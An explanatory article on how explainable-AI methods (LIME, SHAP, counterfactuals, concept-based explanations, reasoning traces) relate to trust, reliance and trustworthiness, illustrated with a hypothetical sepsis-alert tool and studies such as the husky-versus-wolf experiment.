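# Explanation and trust in high-stakes AI: why researchers keep them apart

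## What explanation, trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that builds and tests methods for explaining AI systems. Most modern systems learn from data, and what they learn sits in a mass of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor or a loan officer who has to act on the output would like to know where it came from, and researchers hoped that telling them would lead them to trust the system. When the American defence research agency DARPA launched its XAI programme in 2016, it wanted AI that users could understand, "appropriately trust" and manage, as Atf and Lewis (2025) recount in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*

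In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model, in a paper titled "Why Should I Trust You?". It is the most cited of the 1,156 empirical studies that Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*. The review points out that Ribeiro and colleagues never defined trust. They asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which model participants chose. Participants' answers show their attitude and their choices show how they acted, but neither shows whether the model deserved their trust.

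Later work distinguishes four notions. An *explanation* is information that a person receives about how or why an AI system produced an output. For an alarm that warns of sepsis, the body's runaway and often fatal response to an infection, the explanation might be a list of the measurements that raised the risk score. Some kinds of explanation describe the model's computation more faithfully than others. *Trust* is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at risk. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy for a given task if it merits trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

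### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The distinction between trust and reliance is older than XAI. Lee and See (2004) made it in *Trust in Automation*, a review cited by about a quarter of the studies in Benk and colleagues' collection. They began with cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. After the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

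Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a model from the psychology of attitudes in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this model, and reliance is the behaviour. Trust guides reliance but, in their words, "does not completely determine" it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also raise or lower reliance.

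(Other researchers define trust as the willingness itself, which Lee and See would already count as an intention. The difference does little harm as long as nobody counts the act as trust.)

Lee and See also supplied terms for describing misplaced trust. *Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable it is. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust, which leads to disuse. Because an overall match is a crude target, they add *resolution*, how sharply trust differs between better and worse systems, and *specificity*, whether trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor whose trust has high specificity would rely on a tool for the patients it handles well and watch it closely on the rest.

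People's stated trust in automation is only weakly related to how much they depend on it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between the two and found a weighted average of 0.15, with single results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. At that average, differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in use. Patton and Wickens (2024) reported the same weak link in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, and found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

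Trust still matters for reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had medical doctors diagnose 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI assistant's answer and confidence, and chose again. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. When a doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases of initial disagreement, doctors also rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

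These results conflict less than they seem to, because Patton's correlations compare people with one another, while Srinivasan and Thomason linked each rating to the same person's next decision. Trust could well affect how much one doctor relies on a tool from one decision to the next, yet poorly predict which of two doctors will follow it more often.

Some kinds of trust also predict reliance better than others. In an experiment with a conversational AI adviser, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that only trust in the adviser's competence predicted whether people followed its advice, and it did so weakly.

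Reliance sometimes depends on things other than trust. For *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators a simulated flight workload. Stated trust did not predict how much the aviators used the automation, but the type of task and the workload did. Under heavier load, they more often accepted a prompt to hand a task over. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who doubted the AI but used it constantly, while avoiding the teaching assistants they trusted for fear of looking incompetent. One student called the AI terrible at maths, then explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Benk and colleagues call this "reliance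 without trust". The interviews show that it happens, but eight are too few to show how common it is.

### Trustworthiness, and trust with a warrant

Whether a system merits trust depends on what someone wants from it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term "contract" for a stated behaviour that the user expects, such as correct predictions or equal performance for people of different races. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it, so the same model can be trustworthy to one contract but not to another.

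On this account, people may trust a model that doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust one that does. Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The account's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if someone quietly made the model worse. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

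The definition comes with a test, which is to measure people's trust, change how good the model is, for instance by handicapping it, and measure their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. A doctor who trusts a tool because its screen is impressive might, by luck, trust it exactly as much as it merits. That trust would be calibrated, but it would fail the test because it wouldn't change with the tool's quality.

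Warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. *Extrinsic* trust rests on evidence about behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. *Intrinsic* trust rests on the reasoning, as when the patient trusts the doctor for citing respectable studies. Explanation mainly supports intrinsic trust, and according to Jacovi and Miller it does so only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already considers sound. A layperson could follow every branch of a small decision tree on a specialist question and still not know whether the branches were sensible.

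The proper aims of XAI include increasing trust in trustworthy systems and increasing distrust of untrustworthy ones. For example, an explanation has worked if it discourages a clinician from using a bad tool.

"Reliance" here means acting on advice, as it does in studies of decision-making. Jacovi and Miller use the word in a different sense, which comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which people rely on a stool to hold their weight but do not feel betrayed when it breaks.

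### High stakes, and who decides

Trust requires risk, so asking users "do you trust this model?" measures very little when a wrong output can do no harm or the user already knows the answer. Jacovi and Miller complain that many experiments ask the question under these conditions.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with AI, counts a task as high-stakes if it is irreversible, or if errors would have severe public, financial or legal consequences. *HALF* (2025), a method for weighing unfairness in language models by the harm it does, also includes the speed of the harm as a factor. The European Union's AI Act instead labels specific uses "high-risk", such as recruitment and decisions on access to education, and requires transparency and human oversight for them. Sepsis is high-stakes by either paper's criteria, because a missed case can quickly kill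 the patient.

Higher stakes can change how people behave without changing how much trust they report. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on diagnosis with AI support, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than the low-stakes group, but the median trust score was 3.38 in both.

Here, human-AI collaboration means that the AI advises and a person decides. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the usual research version, in which the human acts as judge and the AI as adviser. The person has their own expertise and can reject the advice. This definition excludes systems that act on their own, such as a car that brakes by itself.

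### One hundred patients

In an invented example, a tool classifies each of 100 patients as having sepsis or not, and it is right on 80. A clinician working alone is right on 70. Their errors only partly overlap. Both are right on 58 patients, only the tool on 22, only the clinician on 12, and neither on 8.

With a yes-or-no answer, the clinician and the tool disagree on exactly 34 patients, the 22 and the 12. They agree on the 8 where both are wrong, so the clinician has no prompt to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If the clinician keeps every shared answer, the pair's result depends on how the clinician resolves the 34 disagreements, and resolving them all correctly gives 92 right answers.

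Suppose the clinician sees the same recommendations under three conditions: with no explanation, with an explanation that makes every recommendation look convincing, and with one that looks convincing mostly when the recommendation is right.

| Condition | Advice followed | Right decisions | Wrong recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78 | 74 | 12 | 14 |
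| Persuasive explanation | 94 | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Discriminating explanation | 81 | 83 | 9 | 8 |

Without an explanation, the clinician does better than alone but worse than the tool. The persuasive explanation leads the clinician to follow 16 more recommendations, of which 10 are right and 6 are wrong, so the number of correct decisions rises by 4, to 78. That is still below the 80 the clinician would get right by following the tool for every patient. An experiment that only compared results with and without the explanation would look like a success, because it would show more reliance, better decisions and quite possibly higher trust scores.

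With the discriminating explanation, the clinician follows the tool only slightly more often, 81 times instead of 78. But six more of the recommendations they follow are right and three fewer are wrong, which raises the number of correct decisions to 83. The explanation that raises reliance most does not lead to the best decisions, and only the discriminating one leads to more correct decisions than the AI makes alone. It supports what researchers call *appropriate reliance*, which they measure in several ways and which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

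Reliance changes with the explanation, but the tool's accuracy is 80 in every row. The table doesn't include trust, and readers can't work it out from the other columns. Jacovi and Miller's test would help check whether clinicians' trust is warranted. Researchers would swap in a tool that is right on only 60 patients, keep the persuasive explanations, and see whether clinicians trust it as much as before. If they do, their trust in the original tool was also unwarranted, even though that tool was more accurate.

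Jacovi and Miller give an even starker example of what discrimination can add. In their example, a yes-or-no model is right half the time, no better than a coin flip, but its errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern makes the model useful without changing its overall accuracy, because the user can anticipate when it is likely to be correct.

The table does simplify one thing badly. It counts a missed sepsis and a false alarm as the same mistake, which no hospital would.

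### Where the views part

Researchers and regulators disagree about what explanation is for. Some hold that explainability is part of what makes an AI system trustworthy, along with properties such as accuracy and robustness. Others would judge an explanation by whether it helps people rely on the AI only when it is right. A more sceptical group has little faith in explanations added afterwards, and wants high-stakes AI to be either thoroughly tested or simple enough to understand without them. Still others think those who deploy AI owe explanations to overseers and to the people affected, regardless of how the explanations affect trust.

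This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on three factual questions. The first is whether real explanations improve decisions or mainly raise trust, as the persuasive one might. The second is whether they can help a clinician notice the 20 patients on whom the tool is wrong. The third is whether they accurately describe what the model did. The view that people are owed explanations depends least on the first two questions, but it does depend on the third, because a patient who wants to challenge a decision gains little from an explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached it.

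## Kinds of explanation and what each tells a user

Researchers have built many methods for explaining AI systems and several competing schemes for classifying those methods. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers on such schemes and found only three distinctions common to them.

One distinction is whether the explanation is built into the model or added afterwards. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can follow its computation directly. For example, a sepsis tool might be a scorecard that adds two points for a fever and three for high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and sounds an alarm at five points. A user can see why the alarm sounded by reading the scorecard. A *post hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that developers apply to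 an opaque model after training it. The distinction is not strict. A decision tree with thousands of branches is interpretable in principle but too large for anyone to follow, and Speith notes that such a model may need post hoc explanation too.

Post hoc methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A *model-agnostic* method works on any model because it only feeds in inputs and reads the outputs. A hospital could apply one to a vendor's sepsis tool without seeing the code. A *model-specific* method uses the internals of one type of model, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how quickly the output changes as each input changes.

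A *local* explanation covers one prediction, while a *global* one covers the whole model. Lactate might matter most to a model's predictions across all of a hospital's patients but hardly at all for a man whose alarm went off because of his heart rate. Even a decision tree too big to grasp as a whole can give a short local explanation, because each patient follows only one path through it.

### Why the taxonomies disagree

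Researchers agree on little beyond these three distinctions. Speith found four kinds of taxonomy. The first sorts methods by how they work, such as altering inputs and watching the output. The second sorts them by what the user gets, such as a list of important inputs or a set of examples. The third describes each method along several independent dimensions, and the fourth mixes all of these approaches.

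Taxonomies can classify the same explanation method under different names. LIME, a 2016 method for explaining single predictions, alters the inputs, uses the results to build a simpler model that approximates the original, and uses that simpler model to identify the important inputs. One taxonomy lists LIME under "surrogate models", another under "explanation by simplification" and another under "feature importance". The first two labels mean the same thing and the third describes a different aspect of the method, but a newcomer could easily think the experts disagreed about what LIME does.

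Some of the disagreements are real, though. For example, two taxonomies with comparable categories differ on which of two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT or integrated gradients, works by altering inputs.

Much of the trouble comes from treating overlapping categories as separate. Speith's own scheme lets a method carry several labels. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed existing surveys to combine their categories. These taxonomies don't help a clinician much, because she has a question about a patient and doesn't care whether the method used to answer it is model-agnostic.

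### Starting from the user's question

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) sorts explanations into six types by the question the user wants answered.

| Question | What a clinician might ask | Usual form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How? | How does the tool turn measurements into a risk score? | The model's rules, a diagram, or a simplified copy of the model |
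| Why? | Why did the alarm sound for this patient? | Feature attribution |
| Why not? | I expected an alarm here. Why was there none? | Feature attribution, set against the expected result |
| What if? | What would the score be with a normal lactate? | Controls for changing an input |
| How to? | What would have to be different for the alarm to stop? | Counterfactual |
| What else? | Which earlier patients were like this one? | Examples from the training data |

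A "what if" explanation shows the user what the output would be for an input they choose, while a "how to" explanation gives the inputs that would produce an output they choose.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) groups experiments on explanation by these questions and finds that the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to how well people performed. The types still differ greatly in what a user could learn from them.

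Users want to know more than this list covers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) sets out 112 questions that also cover the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. A clinician on a maternity ward might learn more from knowing that the developers trained the tool on intensive-care patients than from any explanation of a single alarm.

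### Feature attribution: LIME

*Feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the output. Suppose the sepsis tool puts a patient's risk at 80%. To explain that score, LIME, a feature attribution method, makes thousands of altered copies of her record and runs the tool on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a handful of inputs, and counts the copies closest to her original record most heavily. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation.

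This works for the same reason that a short piece of a curve looks straight. No weighted sum could reproduce the tool for every patient, but one might come close for patients very like this one. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, write the choice of simple model as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the tool, *x* is the patient and *g* is a candidate from the family *G* of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly *g* mimics the tool, and the weighting $\pi_x$ makes errors count most for cases similar to the patient. The term Ω penalises complexity to keep the explanation short enough to read. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

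In Ribeiro and colleagues' best example of what LIME can expose, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Users could not have seen this problem from the accuracy figure alone. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the answer. A doctor who saw an ID number in a list of reasons would know at once that something was wrong.

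Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has limits. If the tool's behaviour is highly non-linear even among near-identical patients, no weighted sum may describe it well. The inputs used in the explanation can also be too crude to capture the model's reason. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, so an explanation that highlights patches of the image would miss this.

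### Feature attribution: SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a year after LIME, borrows a rule from game theory. The rule divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this patient. The share of input *i* is

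$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in that expected output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the inputs could be added.

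A hypothetical sepsis tool uses only temperature and lactate. With neither reading, it estimates the risk at 10%, the average for all patients. For one patient, it estimates a 30% risk from her temperature alone, 40% from her lactate alone, and 80% from both. The two readings can be added in either order.

| Order | Temperature adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 20 points (10 to 30) | 50 points (30 to 80) |
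| Lactate first | 40 points (40 to 80) | 30 points (10 to 40) |
| Average | 30 points | 40 points |

Temperature gets 30 points and lactate gets 40, which add up to the 70 points between 10% and 80%. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They add two more properties. A missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this one has all three properties, and LIME with its usual settings does not.

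In a real tool, forty inputs form more than a trillion groups, so SHAP estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly. Most models also can't run with a reading missing, so SHAP averages the output over values the reading might have had. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, although fever and high lactate often occur together in very sick patients.

The calculation does not include whether the patient has sepsis. If two patients have the same readings but only one is septic, temperature gets 30 points and lactate 40 for both. The shares account for the tool's output, and they add up whether or not that output is correct.

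To spot an error, the clinician therefore needs information that the tool lacks. She may know that the blood sample stood too long before the lab tested it, which can raise the lactate reading, and she can see from the 40 points how much of the alarm depends on that reading. But if another illness caused the fever and raised the patient's lactate, the list will look exactly as it should for sepsis. The list also can't include anything that was never an input. If the tool has no data on the chemotherapy that the patient started last week, chemotherapy won't appear in the list, and its absence is easy to overlook.

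The shares also don't show how the inputs combine. A second tool might give a risk of 40% on temperature alone and 50% on lactate alone, with 10% on neither input and 80% on both, as before. Temperature now adds 30 points in either order and lactate adds 40, so the explanation is identical to the first tool's. But if the lab withdraws the lactate result, the first tool's risk estimate drops to 30% and the second's to 40%. A clinician who wants to know the risk without the lactate result is better off asking "what if?" than subtracting lactate's share.

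### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. For the sepsis tool, the explanation might be that the alarm sounded with lactate at 4.2 but would not have sounded at 1.9, with everything else the same.

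To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for a small change to the record that flips the result. Wachter and colleagues call the ideal the "closest possible world", the one that differs least from the actual case. But the smallest change may be useless to the person who hears about it, such as a borrower who would need to be ten years younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer to give several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person could change.

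They also see an advantage in how little a counterfactual discloses. It explains how the decision depends on facts about the person without describing the millions of numbers inside the model, so a layperson can understand it and the company can keep its trade secrets.

Counterfactuals can be good at showing a clinician which reading to check again. Suppose the tool gives no alarm and explains that it would have given one if the patient's temperature had been 38.6°C instead of 37.2°C. A nurse who knows that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago, which lowers a fever, has a good reason to overrule the tool. But a single counterfactual can also mislead, because it leaves out other changes that would have changed the result. A clinician who is told that a lower lactate reading would have prevented an alarm may repeat the lactate test and never learn that a slightly lower heart rate would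 also have prevented it.

A more basic limit is that counterfactuals describe the model, not the patient's body. Wachter and colleagues compare them to statements about what someone believes, which "need not reflect reality". Their example is a person who trusts people for being Capricorns. It may be true that this person would trust you less if you had another star sign, but you learn nothing about Capricorns from that. Similarly, paracetamol might well silence the sepsis alarm without treating the infection.

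### Examples of similar patients

*Example-based explanations* show past cases that resemble the present one. The sepsis tool might display the five patients in its training data most similar to the current patient. Mohseni and colleagues describe the method as comparing cases by the model's internal representation, so two patients count as similar if the model processes them similarly, whether or not a doctor would consider them alike.

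If all five example patients had just come out of surgery and this patient hasn't, the tool has probably compared her with the wrong patients. But the examples don't show which readings made the patients alike, so the clinician has to guess.

Explanations that show similar past cases can also include what actually happened to those patients, which LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals leave out. If three of the five earlier patients turned out not to have sepsis, the clinician has some direct evidence that alarms for such patients are often false, though five is a tiny sample. The value of that evidence also depends heavily on how the method picks cases. Many methods pick cases for which the model gave the same or a similar output, so the clinician never sees the almost identical patient for whom the alarm did not go off.

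Mohseni and colleagues warn that examples can mislead when the training data include few cases of some kinds. Old people with sepsis sometimes have no fever. If the training data include few such patients, the screen will still show five "most similar" patients, but they may not be very similar.

### Concepts instead of measurements

Attribution can show where the relevant information is without showing what it means. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a 20-year-old "young adult", with an explanation that highlights the person's teeth. The highlight doesn't show whether the classifier used the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. *Concept-based explanations* use ideas like "smiling" instead of pixels or raw readings.

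Some explanations are post hoc. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which lets researchers define a concept after training by collecting examples of it. To test whether a sepsis tool's score is sensitive to "failing kidneys", they would gather records of patients with and without failing kidneys and find the direction inside the network that separates the two groups. They would then check, over many patients, whether a small step in that direction raises the score.

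Concept-based explanations are useful for catching a model that responds to something it shouldn't. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a classifier that recognises doctors in photographs, and uses TCAV to test whether the concept "woman" affects its answer. A hospital could likewise test whether its sepsis tool responds to a patient's poverty. But the result would describe the tool's general behaviour and wouldn't explain a particular alarm, and it would cover only the concepts someone thought to test.

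Other concept-based explanations are built into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues proposed a model that first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Such a tool for sepsis might first predict whether the patient has an infection, poor circulation and failing kidneys, and then calculate the risk from those three predictions. The clinician can see and correct each prediction. If she changes "poor circulation" from yes to no, the tool recalculates the risk.

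Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give an example of a user correcting a model that identifies birds. The model misses the stripes on a bird's chest and predicts the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the model predicts the right one. Their user studies suggest that the approach helps only under some conditions, one of which is that people can easily recognise the concepts.

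A concept bottleneck can expose a wrong intermediate judgement, which the clinician can correct immediately. It helps much less when every concept is right but the answer is still wrong, perhaps because the list of concepts omits the deciding fact. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that in some of these models, the concept scores carry extra information from the input, and the final step uses it. The score for "poor circulation" then reflects more than poor circulation, and correcting it may not have the effect the clinician expects.

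### Reasoning traces

A hospital might also give the patient's notes to a language model and ask for an assessment. Many such models write a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. The trace might list a temperature of 38.9°C, lactate that has doubled since the morning and abdominal surgery three days ago, and conclude that sepsis is likely.

A clinician can check each step against the chart and may find that the model misread a unit, took a blood test from the wrong day, or never considered another cause of the fever. Feature attribution could hardly reveal errors like these, because it shows how much weight each reading got, not how the model interpreted the notes. But even if every step is sound, the answer can still be wrong if the notes themselves are wrong or incomplete.

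The model generates the reasoning trace just as it generates the answer, and the trace may leave out things that influenced the answer. A trace written before the answer can affect it, because the model takes the trace as input, whereas an explanation written afterward can't. Some chatbots show users only a summary of the trace, and that summary is also generated text.

### How people explain things to each other

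Reasoning traces read like something a colleague might say, unlike a list of SHAP values. Miller (2017) thought this difference mattered. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

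Miller's most important finding for XAI is that human explanation is *contrastive*. People usually want to know why something happened rather than something else that they had expected. He calls the event the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. To explain why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", it is enough to point out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings.

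SHAP has a foil too, but the user doesn't choose it. It explains why the risk is 80% rather than the average of 10%. A clinician is more likely to wonder why she should suspect sepsis rather than, say, internal bleeding. Lactate contributes the most in the example, 40 points, but severe bleeding also raises lactate. The fever distinguishes the two, but it comes second on the list. The tool can't answer her question because its developers trained it only to separate sepsis from everything else.

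Miller reports three kinds of contrastive question from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber: why a thing has one property rather than another, why it has a property that another thing lacks, and why it has a property now that it didn't have before. On a hospital ward these might become "why sepsis and not bleeding?", "why her and not the woman in the next bed?" and "why now and not at noon?" A comparison with the average patient answers none of them very well. The last could be fairly easy to answer better, since some attribution methods, such as DeepLIFT, let the user set the reference case. The patient's own readings from noon would be an obvious choice.

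Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber themselves think people sometimes ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity and want the whole causal story. Even when people have a foil in mind, they often don't state it, so a program has to ask for it or guess.

Human explanations are also *selective*. An event has countless causes, and people pick one or two, with some bias. LIME selects mechanically. Its designers cap the number of inputs it shows, and it keeps those that do most to reproduce the model's output, whereas a colleague would pick the ones that bear on the question. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A clinician who hears only that 80% of similar patients had sepsis still doesn't know why this patient might have it.

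Finally, explanation is *social*. It is part of a conversation, and the person explaining adapts it to what they think the listener already knows. A nurse who has just taken the patient's temperature doesn't need to hear about the fever. Miller thinks much XAI work only displays a list of causes, which he doesn't yet count as explaining.

Miller himself notes that copying human habits of explanation is dangerous because people also explain in order to persuade. If the aim is to win the user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may work better than the true cause. The persuasive explanations in the example of the hundred patients worked in much this way.

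This is why it helps to separate explaining an output from *justifying* it. In Miller's usage, a justification gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how the system reached it. Suppose the sepsis tool sounds the alarm mainly because the patient is in intensive care, where sepsis is common. She also has a fever and high lactate, so a doctor could justify the alarm, and she may really have sepsis, but the explanation for the alarm is still that she is in intensive care. The justification may be all the clinician needs to start antibiotics. The hospital needs the explanation, because a tool that mostly responds to the ward will miss septic patients elsewhere.

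## The view that explainability is part of what makes AI trustworthy

The oldest argument for explainable AI is that people who can see a model's reasons can compare them with what they already know, and so judge whether to trust it. For example, a hospital that finds its sepsis tool relies mainly on which ward a patient is in can retrain the tool or stop using it. In a newer, more modest version of the view, explainability is one of several properties that a trustworthy system should have, along with others such as accuracy, security and fairness.

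### Judging a model by its reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues started from the practical worry that people won't use a model they don't trust, but they wanted explanations to do more than win people over. In their flu example, a doctor who sees which symptoms led to a prediction can use her own medical knowledge to accept or reject it. They also distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. (Both descriptions use the word "trust", so neither quite defines it.) To help people judge a whole model, they proposed showing a small, varied set of predictions, each with its explanation.

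DARPA had the same hope on a larger scale. It called for proposals in 2016, and in May 2017 eleven teams began building explainable systems and a twelfth began studying the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. One intended user was an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge multimedia collections and often raises false alarms. The analyst should be able to find out why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. Feature attribution helps mainly with the first of these.

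DARPA expected the most accurate models to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call "notional" because it shows an assumed trade-off rather than measurements. The teams tried to get around the trade-off by changing neural networks to learn more explainable features, improving interpretable models, and inferring a simpler model from an opaque one's behaviour, as LIME does.

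The evaluation plan did not count higher trust as a success in itself. Each team was to compare people who received full explanations from its system, partial explanations or none, as well as people using a leading system that couldn't produce explanations. The measures covered users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether their trust was appropriate. Teams could earn "extra credit" if users found and corrected errors. The psychologists' model of the process explicitly allowed for explanations that lead to inappropriate trust.

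### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows the original hope for explainability at its best. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

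They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

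Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations therefore reduced trust in a classifier that was untrustworthy.

The experiment is weak evidence on its own. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway after Ribeiro and colleagues asked them how the algorithm worked. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same numbers. This is why Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust requires researchers to vary how good the model is. Snow is also an easy clue, because everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf, whereas a sepsis tool that gives lactate too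 much weight looks a lot like one that gives it the right weight.

Another experiment in the same paper did compare a better model with a worse one. Ribeiro and colleagues took a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and trained a cleaned version without many of the irrelevant words. On held-out posts, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, which were not in the training data, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions for up to six documents and usually picked the better one.

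Ribeiro and colleagues also asked such people to improve the original classifier by crossing out words in its explanations that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The explanations made the model itself more trustworthy, and did not just change people's opinion of it.

### One requirement among several

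In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Union published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines are not law, unlike the later AI Act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar list of seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The table roughly matches the two lists, using Longo and colleagues' wording for the European one.

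| EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparency and explainability | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Privacy awareness and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
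| Human agency and oversight | No separate item |
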